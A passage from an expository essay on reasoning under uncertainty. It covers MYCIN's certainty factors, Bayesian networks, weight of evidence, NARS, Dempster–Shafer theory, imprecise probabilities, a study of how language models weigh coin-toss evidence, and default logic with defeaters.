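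An uncertain rule usually has only the first property. In *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), Heckerman and Horvitz illustrate this with three jars of jelly beans. One jar has a black bean and a white one, another has two white beans, and the third has two black ones. You pick a jar at random, draw a bean, put it back and draw again. If the first bean is black, the probability of the mixed jar stays at one third, so the rule "if black, then mixed jar" should have a certainty factor of 0. But if the first bean is white and the second is black, the jar must be the mixed one, so the same rule should have a certainty factor of 1.

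The draws are independent if we know which jar they come from, but not if we know only that it *isn't* the mixed one, because that leaves two very different jars and a white bean rules one of them out. In general, the independence condition fails when several pieces of evidence bear on a set of three or more rival explanations. MYCIN had many such sets, since an infection can have many causes. Idiot Bayes requires independence only given each explanation, which the draws satisfy, so certainty factors need a stronger assumption here than the method they were meant to improve on.

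MYCIN's own team had noticed the problem years before. In 1976 Victor Yu was writing rules for meningitis with certainty factors as low as 0.05, expecting several of them together to pass the 0.2 threshold. Clancey doubted that anyone could choose such numbers without considering the other rules, and circulated a memo with three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

- If the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain, expect rain (0.1).
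- If it is summer, expect rain (−0.9).
- If there are many clouds, expect rain (0.1).

When all three conditions held, MYCIN's formula at the time gave −0.71, but Clancey wanted 0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain are much more informative in summer than in winter. The revised formula would have given −0.88, which is even further off. Clancey concluded that interacting pieces of evidence belong in a single rule, and admitted assuming for too long that rules were modular because they looked like separate objects.

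Another colleague, Jan Aikins, asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging the system. Yu replied that adding rules was already easy, and that the difficulty came when the system then started recommending the wrong treatment.

### The burglar alarm

Certainty factors also restrict how rules can connect. According to Heckerman, confidence can pass consistently through a network of rules only if the network is a tree. A network is not a tree if, for example, one finding supports two hypotheses that each have other evidence of their own.

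The standard example is the story of Mr. Holmes, who hears from a neighbour that the burglar alarm at home is ringing. Earthquakes can also set off the alarm, and the radio then reports one. Suppose the probability of a burglary on a given night is 0.001, and the probability of an earthquake is 0.002, independently of burglaries. The table gives the chance that the alarm rings in each situation, and what to expect over a million nights:

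| | Nights | Chance of alarm | Nights with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Burglary only | 998 | 0.94 | 938.1 |
| Earthquake only | 1,998 | 0.29 | 579.4 |
| Neither | 997,002 | 0.001 | 997.0 |

The alarm rings on about 2,516 nights, and there is a burglary on 940 of them. If Holmes were certain that the alarm was ringing, the probability of a burglary would be 940/2,516, or about 0.37. After news of an earthquake, only the first and third rows remain possible, and the probability falls to 1.9/581.3, or about 0.003. Philosophers and computer scientists call this explaining away. The earthquake accounts for the alarm, so the alarm is no longer a strong reason to suspect a burglar.

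The alarm is still some evidence of a burglary, because it roughly triples the probability, from 0.001 to 0.003. But without the news from the radio, the alarm multiplied the odds of a burglary by about 600. No single certainty factor for "if alarm, then burglary" can be right in both cases.

Chaining the rules makes the problem worse. In Heckerman's version of the network, an earthquake supports the alarm with a certainty factor of 0.95, and the alarm supports a burglary with 0.99. The formula for chains multiplies these to get 0.94, so news of an earthquake makes Holmes much more confident that there has been a burglary. This step would be sensible if the evidence for the alarm were a neighbour's phone call, which is an effect of the alarm. But an earthquake could explain the alarm without a burglary, and the alarm's certainty factor doesn't show which kind of evidence produced it.

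A programmer could try to fix this with a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary. With the probabilities above, the rule's certainty factor would have to be about −0.99 if the alarm has rung, but 0 if Holmes knows nothing about the alarm, because earthquakes don't deter burglars. The reliable solution is to write a separate rule for each combination of observations. Heckerman and Horvitz do this for the phone call and the radio report, giving a burglary 0.8 if there is a call but no report and 0.1 if there are both. But if the broadcast were garbled and Holmes had to infer the earthquake from many small clues, the number of rules would grow exponentially with the number of clues.

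A related error occurs when pieces of evidence share a source. If radio, television and newspaper reports each support a claim with a certainty factor of 0.6, MYCIN's formula combines the three factors into 0.94, even when all three reports rely on the same telephone interview.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network, also called a belief network, represents the direct connections between variables and derives the indirect ones. The designer draws a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Holmes's network has arrows from burglary and earthquake to alarm, from earthquake to radio report, and from alarm to each neighbour's phone call. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The "chance of alarm" column above is the alarm's table.

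A missing arrow also carries information. There is no arrow from burglary to phone call, because a burglary affects the call only by setting off the alarm. Once Holmes knows whether the alarm rang, learning about a burglary wouldn't change the probability of a call. With these assumptions, the probability of any complete situation is a product of entries from the tables:

P(burglary, earthquake, alarm, report, call) = P(burglary) × P(earthquake) × P(alarm | burglary, earthquake) × P(report | earthquake) × P(call | alarm)

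To find the probability of a burglary given some observations, the program computes this product for every situation that fits the observations. It then divides the sum of the products for situations with a burglary by the sum of all the products. The table of a million nights showed the same calculation for burglary, earthquake and alarm. Nobody has to write a rule that an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because that effect follows from the alarm's table and appears only when there is evidence about the alarm.

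Heckerman's network includes two neighbours, so it has six yes-or-no variables. It needs 12 probabilities, while a full list covering every combination would need 63. The designer can also choose the direction of the arrows. MYCIN's rules had to go from evidence to hypothesis, but physicians generally find it easier to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom than how often the symptom means the disease. The first estimate is also more stable, because the second changes with how common each disease is.

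Bayesian networks are modular in a weaker sense than logical rules are. Suppose Holmes remembers that it is April Fools' Day and that the neighbour has a grudge. The designer adds a node for this with an arrow to the phone call, then revises the call's probability table and leaves the other tables unchanged.

In a network, a yes-or-no variable with two causes needs four probabilities, but one with ten causes needs 1,024. Heckerman and Horvitz mention a method by Kim and Pearl that can often calculate these probabilities from the effect of each cause separately, but it requires a further assumption about how the causes interact. Calculating with a network also takes more work than multiplying certainty factors. Adding up every situation is easy for six variables, but thirty yes-or-no variables have over a billion combinations. Better algorithms use the missing arrows to avoid most of this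 work, so they help least when nearly every variable influences every other. Heckerman and Horvitz argue that representing the same dependencies with rules would usually take at least as much work. A network can also be wrong, for instance if its designer leaves out an arrow between two neighbours who talk to each other before calling.

### The case for certainty factors

Certainty factors improved on idiot Bayes in one respect, by allowing intermediate steps between evidence and conclusion. Holmes's two neighbours both call because of the alarm, so their calls aren't independent given a burglary. Idiot Bayes would wrongly treat them as independent, but MYCIN's chains could include the alarm as an intermediate step. Heckerman grants this but concludes that the certainty-factor model is no more useful overall.

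MYCIN's task also tolerated some error, because the program only had to identify a group of leading diagnoses to treat, not the single best one. Buchanan and Shortliffe agree that there would be reason to doubt the method if it had to pick just one. Adams accepts that MYCIN succeeded despite the theoretical objections, probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, but expects the method to do worse in many other fields. Adams's assessment seems the fairest. MYCIN's builders had a working system before Bayesian networks were a practical alternative, and they had tested how much its advice depended on the numbers.

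Many others copied the method. MYCIN's team released a version without the medical rules, called EMYCIN, and Wyatt credits it with encouraging universities and companies to experiment with expert systems in the early 1980s. These later systems didn't necessarily have short chains or drugs that covered several diagnoses.

Recording changes in belief can be useful even in a system based on probability. Heckerman suggests that a program could explain a diagnosis by listing each finding and how much it contributed, as a system for diagnosing dyspepsia in Glasgow already did. A doctor who suspects that a patient is understating how much they drink could also tell the program how much talking to the patient changed the doctor's belief. The program could then apply that change to its own prior, which may differ from the doctor's.

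By 1992 Shortliffe had joined the critics in recommending a successor to certainty factors. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman call Bayesian networks a promising approach to building practical expert systems. Pathfinder, an expert system based on probability, was already helping pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) describe it in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*.

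Buchanan and Shortliffe write that a certainty factor of 0.2 in MYCIN could mean that the evidence had a small but well-measured effect, or that the person who wrote the rule suspected a connection and was only 20% sure of it. MYCIN's builders wanted to express this difference, but neither a certainty factor nor an ordinary probability records it. Buchanan and Shortliffe later found that parts of their model were special cases of Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an agent leave some of its belief uncommitted when it has little evidence.

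## How much evidence stands behind a confidence number

Suppose a gambler has two coins. Nobody has tossed the first, and the second has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. The gambler could reasonably give heads a probability of 0.5 for both. But if each coin then lands heads five times in a row, the gambler should change that number a lot for the first coin and hardly at all for the second. The 0.5 doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, and neither did MYCIN's certainty factors.

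In "The Weight of Arguments", a chapter of his 1921 book *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its "weight". Favourable evidence raises the probability of a claim and unfavourable evidence lowers it, but both add to its weight. Roughly, probability depends on the difference between the two and weight on their sum. A claim and its denial always have the same weight, because any evidence about one is also evidence about the other.

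Keynes doubted that anyone could measure the weight of evidence in general. One body of evidence has more weight than another if it includes all of the other and adds to it, but it is hard to compare a thousand tosses of a coin with an X-ray of it. He wrote of the whole question, "I remain uncertain as to how much importance to attach to it."

### Two numbers for every claim

Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, measures weight by counting. Pei Wang designed NARS, a reasoning program for situations in which knowledge and computing time always fall short. Let w+ be the number of observations that support a claim and w the number that bear on it either way. NARS attaches two numbers to the claim:

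f = w+ / w and c = w / (w + k)

Wang calls f the frequency and c the confidence. The constant k sets how much future evidence to compare with past evidence, and its default value is 1. With that default, c is the evidence the system has now as a share of what it will have after one more observation. It is 0 with no evidence and 0.5 after one observation, and it approaches 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it.

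| Record | f | c | f after one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 75 successes in 100 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

After three successes in four observations, the next observation will move f to either 0.60 or 0.80. The width of that interval, 0.20, equals 1 − c, so a high c means that the next observation can't change f very much.

To combine two sources, NARS adds up their observations. If one source reports that nine crows out of ten were black and another reports three out of four, the total is 12 out of 14. That gives an f of 0.86 and a c of 0.93. The c is higher than that of either source alone, even though the two frequencies differ. NARS adds observations only if it can establish that the sources don't share any. If they do, it keeps the judgement with the higher c. This avoids MYCIN's mistake of counting one telephone interview three times, but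 it also discards anything new in the other source.

Inference lowers confidence (c). Suppose NARS has two premises, each with a frequency (f) of 1 and a c of 0.9. If it deduces that swans are animals because swans are birds and birds are animals, the conclusion has a c of 0.81. If it generalises from one white swan to all swans, the conclusion has a c of 0.45, because a single example counts as at most one observation.

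When NARS has to choose between claims, it combines the two numbers into one:

e = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5

This pulls the frequency towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. Three successes in four trials give 0.70, and 75 in 100 give just under 0.75. A system with a larger k is more cautious. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" and finds no best value for it.

Even a c of 0.999 doesn't make a claim likely to be accurate. In *Measurements of Uncertainty*, his course notes at Temple University, Wang warns that high confidence means a belief is less sensitive to new evidence, not that it is closer to reality. If a dishonest witness reports a thousand coin tosses, the system counts them all as evidence unless it discounts the witness's reports. And if someone swaps the coin, a high c makes the system slow to revise its estimate.

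Wang also evaluates each claim on its own evidence and accepts that the results needn't form one consistent set of probabilities. The e values for a claim and its denial add up to 1, which rules out the simplest Dutch book. But "the door is wide open" could still get a higher value than "the door is open" if the two claims were evaluated on different observations.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that ordinary probabilities already contain this information. The coin has some unknown rate of heads, and the agent can spread its belief over the possible rates. If it starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then sees h heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule gives

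P(heads on the next toss) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

The agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to heads on the next flip of either of the gambler's coins. But it considers every rate of heads equally likely for the first coin, while it believes the second coin's rate is probably within a few percentage points of one half. One more head would raise the probability to 0.667 for the first coin and 0.5005 for the second.

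The agent's beliefs about the two coins also differ before anyone tosses them again. The probability that the next two tosses will both be heads is 1/3 for the first coin, because it might have a strong bias, and almost exactly 1/4 for the second. So the agent's beliefs as a whole reflect the weight of evidence, even though its probability for the next toss does not.

When k is 2, Wang's formula for e is the same as the other approach's. Wang acknowledges the resemblance but denies that the coin must have a fixed rate to discover, and argues that a probability for a probability would itself need a probability, and so on forever. This regress seems avoidable, because if the agent's distribution over rates is simply its degree of belief, it isn't an estimate of anything further. The objection to a fixed rate is more serious because real rates change, but Wang's counts also treat old and new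 observations alike.

Keynes objected that the spread of a distribution doesn't measure the weight of evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row and then tails five times. After the five tails, the agent has 50% more evidence but is less sure how often the coin lands heads. The standard deviation of its distribution, a measure of spread, has risen from 0.077 to 0.113. A Bayesian who wants to know the weight should look at the number of tosses, not the spread.

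The starting distribution is the harder problem. Treating all rates as equally likely has the same effect as having already seen one head and one tail, even though someone who knows nothing about the coin has seen neither. "Equally likely" can also mean different things. In a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. Half the cubes have sides under 50 centimetres if all side lengths are equally likely, but only a quarter do if all face areas are equally likely. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer either answer. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) offers a solution that gives up the single starting distribution.

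### Belief left uncommitted

Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets an agent leave part of its belief undivided. Smith (2022) explains it in *Respecting evidence* with a crime that has six suspects, three women and three men. The agent has one unit of belief, or mass, to distribute, and it can give some of this mass to a group of suspects without dividing it among the members.

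A witness reports that a woman left the building. Suppose the agent gives 0.8 to the group of three women and leaves 0.2 on all six suspects. It doesn't give the 0.2 to the men, because a doubt about the witness is no evidence against a man. Each claim then gets two numbers:

- Its **belief** is the total mass on groups that lie entirely within the claim.
- Its **plausibility** is the total mass on groups that overlap the claim, which equals 1 minus the belief in its denial.

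"A woman did it" has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1. "A man did it" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2. For "Alice did it", the values are 0 and 1, because the evidence neither singles her out nor counts against her. With ordinary probabilities, the agent would have to split the 0.8 among the three women, though it has no evidence about how to do so.

For the untested coin, the agent can leave all its mass on "heads or tails", so heads has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. For the coin with a thousand tosses, it can put about half its mass on each side, so both numbers are about 0.5. These numbers distinguish the two coins, but the theory doesn't specify how much mass to commit after four tosses. Once the agent has committed all its mass, belief and plausibility no longer show whether it saw a thousand tosses or a million.

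Dempster's rule combines independent sources. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the suspects the two groups have in common. Suppose a second witness reports seeing Alice leave, and the agent assigns 0.5 of this report's mass to Alice and 0.5 to the group of all six suspects. The combined masses are 0.5 for Alice, 0.4 for the women and 0.1 for everyone, so the belief that a woman did it rises to 0.9. If two sources support the same claim with masses x and y, the combined mass is x + y − xy. This is MYCIN's formula for two favourable rules, and it fails in the same way if the sources aren't independent.

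### Two doctors who disagree

When two groups have no members in common, Dempster's rule discards the mass their combination would have received and scales up the rest until it adds up to 1. In 1984 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an example in which this goes badly wrong. One doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. If the patient has only one of these conditions, the doctors agree only on the tumour, which gets 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales the 0.0001 up to 1, making the tumour certain even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

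One defence of the rule is that its result follows from the masses the doctors assigned. The first doctor gave concussion zero mass, which rules it out, and the second did the same for meningitis. If both are right, only the tumour is left. Bayes' rule would give the same answer from the same zeros.

On this view, the mistake was to treat the doctors as infallible. If each report has a 5% chance of being worthless, the agent should assign 0.05 of each doctor's mass to the set of all three conditions. The same rule then yields a belief of about 0.48 in each of meningitis and concussion, and about 0.01 in the tumour.

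The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, which documents a software package for belief functions, follows a 2005 reply by R. Haenni. It assumes only that at least one of the doctors is right, and gets a plausibility of 0.99 each for meningitis and concussion and about 0.02 for a tumour. The agent then puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion" but can't say which, much as a sensible person would after hearing two doctors flatly disagree.

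These replies work, but they show that Dempster's rule depends on a judgement about the sources that the masses don't contain. The discarded 0.9999 was also a useful warning that at least one report was probably wrong, and scaling up the remainder hides that warning. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* goes further and argues that the rule cannot manage conflict between sources at all. It recommends PCR5, which shares the conflicting mass among the conditions involved. In Zadeh's example, PCR5 gives meningitis and concussion nearly 0.5 each.

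### Sets of probabilities

Another way to represent thin evidence is to use a set of probability functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee, with each function representing one member's opinion. The members all give heads a probability of about 0.5 for the coin with a thousand tosses, but for the untested coin they may give anything from 0 to 1. When new evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule.

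The economist Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows why someone might want to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they simply prefer the bet they are more likely to win, the first choice implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies that it is less probable, so no single assignment of probabilities fits both. An agent that uses ranges can give red exactly 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3, which lets it avoid the bets whose chances it doesn't know.

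Other explanations include a reasonable suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. Keeping the whole set of probabilities, not only the ranges, also matters because the probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but the probability of "blue or yellow" is exactly 2/3 in every member of the set.

Updating a set can have a strange result, known as dilation. Suppose you toss a fair coin without looking at it. A sealed box holds one marble, red or blue, and you have no idea which, so your committee gives red every probability from 0 to 1. Someone who has seen both now tells you that either the coin is heads and the marble red, or the coin is tails and the marble blue. Take a member who gives red a probability r. For this member, the report had a probability of

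0.5 × r + 0.5 × (1 − r) = 0.5

and the probability of heads given the report is (0.5 × r) / 0.5, or r. Your range for heads has widened from exactly 0.5 to everything between 0 and 1. If the informant had reported the opposite pairing, each member would have moved to 1 − r, and the range would have widened just as much. You could therefore have known in advance that any answer would leave you with no opinion about a fair coin.

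Smith argues that belief functions avoid dilation, and in this example Dempster's rule does keep heads at 0.5 after either answer. But it also moves red from a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 to exactly 0.5 for both, whichever answer you hear. This seems no less strange than dilation, since a report linking the marble to a coin toss always settles how confident to be about the marble. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) calls this opposite effect contraction and proves that one updating rule can produce dilation where a rival rule produces contraction. Neither effect can occur if an agent gives each claim a single precise probability and updates by Bayes' rule. Still, Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion count as rational in a much broader class of theories, so dilation alone may not be a good reason to reject sets of probabilities.

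Vallinder presses a more practical objection, belief inertia, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. If the committee is to represent complete ignorance about a coin, it should presumably include very stubborn members. One might start out as sure as if a million tosses had produced 10% heads. After 750 heads in 1,000 real tosses, this member still gives heads a probability of about 0.10. After any finite number of tosses, some even more stubborn members will have barely moved, so the committee's range will still be everything between 0 and 1.

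Bradley replies that a large class of sets doesn't have the problem. In a model by the statistician Peter Walley, every member's starting probability counts for the same limited number of tosses, s. The range after h heads in n tosses then runs from h/(n + s) to (h + s)/(n + s). Wang points out that NARS uses the same interval, with k in place of s. With s equal to 1, three heads in four again give 0.60 to 0.80. But someone has to choose s, and complete ignorance gives no reason to leave out members whose starting probabilities count for far more tosses. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this as a dilemma for anyone who wants beliefs to reflect only the evidence.

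For repeated events such as coin tosses, the choice between these methods matters less than it first appears, because Wang's pair, Walley's range and a Bayesian distribution all need the same two counts and an assumption about how many observations the starting opinion is worth. Sets and belief functions add more when the evidence isn't a count, as with the six suspects.

### What 64 coin tosses are worth to a language model

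A language model's stated probability might reflect the right amount of evidence or none at all. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) measured this in nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

Each model received evidence about a coin in one of several forms. A record listed the outcomes in order, as a string of H's and T's. A summary gave only the counts, such as 48 heads and 16 tails. An ideal observer would make the same prediction from either, because only the counts matter. The researchers then added 16 new tosses, of which 25% or 75% were heads, and checked how far the model's estimate moved.

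They calculated the weight from two slopes. The first, a, is how closely the final estimate follows the old proportion of heads, and the second, S, is how closely it follows the new one. With m new tosses, the weight is

w = m × a / S

For an ideal observer who starts with all rates equally likely and sees 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. For a model that gave the old and new proportions equal influence, w would be 16.

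Without written reasoning, 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The result also depended on the question. Li and colleagues asked either for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the probability of heads on the next toss, which should make no difference. These are the weights for four of the models:

| | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
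|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models were no closer to 64 overall. Some averages also combine very different answers. When Qwen3-235B was given a summary and asked to predict the next 100 tosses, 74% of its answers repeated the old proportion, with no adjustment for the new tosses.

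A more direct test used pairs of prompts, one with a record and one with a summary, for which a model gave almost the same estimate. In four of the six smaller models, adding the same 16 new tosses to both prompts moved the summary-based estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record-based one. In Qwen3.8-27B, the record-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far as the summary-based one. Only in Qwen3-32B did both estimates move by similar amounts, and only when the model was asked about the next toss.

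Li and colleagues propose that the models reread the text each time they answer instead of storing a count of the evidence, so the weight of the evidence depends on what they get from that reading. Several experiments fit this account. In one, the researchers hid the first 48 of 64 outcomes from the later parts of Llama-3.1-8B's computation. The record of outcomes kept only 29% of its weight, even though the model had access to the first 48 when it processed the other 16.

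They also used steering vectors, patterns added directly to a model's internal activity. In two 8-billion-parameter models, a vector could change the probability of heads on the next toss about as much as a different record of tosses would have. It hardly changed the models' estimates when they were asked about the coin. Sixteen new tosses then removed most of the vector's effect on the next outcome, while a passage of the same length about a town library left it in place. But in Qwen3.8-27B the effect lasted at least as well as that of a real record, so the account may not hold for every kind of model. Most of this model's layers carry information forward in a running state instead of retrieving it from the earlier text, though the experiment can't establish that this is the cause.

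### Writing the counts down

The weights became nearly correct when Li and colleagues had three of the nine models, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B, reason in writing before they answered. Sixty-four tosses then counted as 58 to 67 in either form. In nearly every case, the model wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a single proportion from the total.

Reasoning also introduced counting errors. In one example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that had 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. After a record of 64 tosses and 16 new ones, the three models' answers matched the true counts in 64% to 79% of cases, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary. Counting also made responses longer. The median response to a record was about 1,900 to 11,100 tokens, more than twice as long as for a summary.

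Three proprietary models did much better than the open ones had done without reasoning. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, treated 64 tosses as worth 67 to 72 in a record but only 39 to 49 in a summary. Gemini 4 Argon treated them as worth 58 to 64 across both forms, and Claude Opus 5.5 as worth 66 in both. Claude's reasoning can't be switched off and typically ran to about 156 tokens, so its result may come from the same written arithmetic. Gemini reasoned on only 5% of the prompts. Because these companies don't publish how their models work, outsiders can't tell whether Gemini keeps something like a count or does the arithmetic without showing it in its replies.

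These results matter for long-running agents, which often replace their earlier history with a summary to save space. A summary can preserve an agent's current estimate and still change how the agent responds to the next piece of evidence. The error can go in either direction, so no fixed correction will remove it. Suppose a coding agent has run a test four times and seen it fail three times. If its notes contain only "this test usually fails", the agent can't later tell whether "usually" is based on four runs or four hundred. Writing "failed 3 of 4 runs" keeps that information, but Li and colleagues found that a stated count helps only if the model calculates with it.

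The experiments used coin tosses that the models could read directly, and did not test external memory or retrieval. An agent's evidence is also rarely as uniform as coin tosses, since one careful test can be worth more than ten hurried ones. Filbry and colleagues advise that AI systems doing science should carry a record of their probabilities between conversations. The results still suggest that this record should include the counts behind each probability, which ordinary code can add up. It should also note which observations went into each count, so that failures reported in two summaries of the same log are not counted twice.

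## Conclusions that new information can defeat

The counts of observations behind a confidence number show how far it should move when more evidence of the same kind arrives. But a single fact of a different kind can outweigh a thousand observations if it shows that the case at hand is an exception or that the evidence was weak all along.

The standard example is a bird called Tweety. Most birds fly, so someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin or a kiwi, they have good reason to retract that conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*, even though their earlier information is all still true.

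### How default logic handles the penguin

Ordinary logic is poorly suited to rules with exceptions, as Raymond Reiter showed in *On Reasoning by Default*. "All birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly" contradict each other as soon as there is one penguin. Listing the exceptions removes the contradiction, so that all birds fly except penguins, ostriches, fledglings and so on. But if a program knows only that a bird is called Tweety, it can't prove that Tweety is none of these, so it can't use the rule to conclude that Tweety flies.

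Reiter's solution was to let the program apply the rule whenever it fails to prove that there is an exception. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, turned this idea into a formal system. Each default in it has three parts. In the notation of Antoniou's *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, the default for Tweety is

bird(Tweety) : flies(Tweety) / flies(Tweety)

The part before the colon is the prerequisite, which the program must already have established. The part between the colon and the slash is the justification, which the program may assume unless something already established contradicts it. The part after the slash is the conclusion, which here is the same as the justification but doesn't have to be.

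Suppose the program starts with the fact that Tweety is a bird and two strict rules, that penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly. It then reasons as follows:

1. "Tweety is a bird" is among the facts, so the prerequisite holds.
2. The program looks for a proof that Tweety doesn't fly. The only rule that could provide one applies to penguins, and nothing implies that Tweety is a penguin. The program may therefore assume that Tweety flies.
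3. It adds "Tweety flies" to its conclusions, along with anything that follows from it.
4. No other default applies, so it stops.

Logicians call the finished set of conclusions an extension. It is one reasonable picture of the world, given the facts and the defaults.

If the program starts again with the added fact that Tweety is a penguin, the prerequisite still holds, but in step 2 the program finds a proof that Tweety doesn't fly, which blocks the default. The new extension contains "Tweety doesn't fly". The default hasn't changed. As Doyle (1982) explains in *Some Theories of Reasoned Assumptions*, a rule of this kind keeps producing conclusions about new birds even after the program has come across flightless ones.

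Defaults can conflict. Antoniou imagines someone who belongs to both the Greens and a motoring association. Greens normally dislike cars, and members of motoring associations normally like them. Whichever default the program applies first blocks the other, so there are two possible sets of conclusions, called extensions. A cautious program accepts only the conclusions in both extensions, so it draws no conclusion about whether this person likes cars.

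In other conflicts, one default should clearly take precedence. Suppose "penguins don't fly" were only a default, because a penguin with a jet pack might fly. There would again be two extensions, and Tweety would fly in one of them. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, proposes preferring the more specific default. The rule about penguins then overrides the rule about birds, because every penguin is a bird but not every bird is a penguin.

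Default reasoning is also common in everyday software. In one of Reiter's examples, a traveller finds no direct flight from Vancouver to New York in Air Canada's timetable and concludes that there isn't one, so the airline doesn't have to list the pairs of cities it doesn't connect. Similarly, a program that plans to paint a box can assume that painting it won't move any other object, unless it can prove otherwise. These defaults make a vast number of explicit statements unnecessary, but the one about flights works only if the timetable is complete. If the airline hasn't yet entered its flights to Chicago, a traveller will wrongly conclude that there are none.

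Default logic is also hard to compute. To apply a default, a program must establish that something has no proof, and Reiter points out that no algorithm can do this in every case. A practical program has to use a simpler language or stop searching after a while. If it stops too early, it may miss the proof that Tweety is a penguin.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original grounds support the conclusion, without being a reason to believe that the conclusion is false.

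Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, gives the example of an object that looks red. You conclude that it is red, and then learn that red lights are shining on it. You can no longer rely on how it looks, so you should go back to whatever opinion you had before you looked. The lights aren't evidence that the object is some other colour, because red objects also look red in red light. If a friend who had seen the object in daylight told you it was white, that would be a rebutting defeater, and you might reasonably conclude that it is white.

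Default logic can express both undercutting and rebutting defeaters. Antoniou gives the example of a rule of thumb among German football organisers that a game will take place unless there is snow in the stadium, and represents it in two ways. The first is a default whose justification is "there is no snow". News of snow blocks this default and leaves open whether the game will take place. The second is a default whose justification is "the game will take place", together with a strict rule that snow means no game. News of snow then implies that the game is off. In Pollock's terms, the snow is an undercutting defeater in the first representation and a rebutting defeater in the second.

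The news that Tweety is a penguin is a defeater of both kinds. It is a reason to believe that Tweety doesn't fly, since penguins don't. Pollock also treats the step from "most birds fly" to "Tweety flies" as a statistical inference, which should use the most specific facts for which the agent has probabilities. Penguins have a different probability of flying from birds in general, so the news undercuts the original inference too. Pollock argues that every convincing case for preferring specific information involves a special kind of inference with this requirement. If so, Poole's preference shouldn't be a general rule for all defaults.

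A defeater can itself be defeated. In another version of Pollock's white swan example, the observer never sees a black swan, but Herbert, an ornithologist, tells them that not all swans are white, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, whom they consider very reliable, tells them that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's testimony, so the original conclusion is justified again. An agent therefore shouldn't delete an argument as soon as something defeats it.

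Some arguments defeat themselves. Suppose Robert reports that a nearby elephant looks pink. Most people are truthful, so there is presumably a pink elephant near Robert. But Robert becomes unreliable around pink elephants. Accepting the conclusion therefore undercuts the testimony that supports it, while rejecting it removes the reason to doubt that testimony. According to Pollock, Reiter's default logic has no extension in such a case, which also leaves a program unable to sort good conclusions from bad ones on unrelated subjects. Pollock's reasoning program, OSCAR, rejects the conclusion that there is a pink elephant and keeps the rest.

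### Keeping a record of reasons

When a program withdraws a conclusion, it may also have to withdraw others that it based on that conclusion. Reiter describes a travel planner that assumes by default that a customer will start from Palo Alto, and plans the whole trip on that basis. It then learns that the customer will start from Los Angeles. The first leg has to change, and perhaps the last, but the middle can stay the same. To know which parts to change, the planner needs a record of what each part depends on.

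In 1979 Jon Doyle described a program that keeps such records, known as a truth maintenance system or reason maintenance system. In Doyle's later formulation, a reason has the form "A without B gives C", meaning that the program should adopt C if it holds A and doesn't hold B. The records for a simple trip might look like this:

| Conclusion (C) | Based on (A) | Unless (B) |
|---|---|---|
| The trip starts in Palo Alto | The customer has asked for a trip | The customer starts somewhere else |
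| Fly from San Francisco on Monday | The trip starts in Palo Alto | |
| Take a taxi to San Francisco airport | Fly from San Francisco on Monday | |
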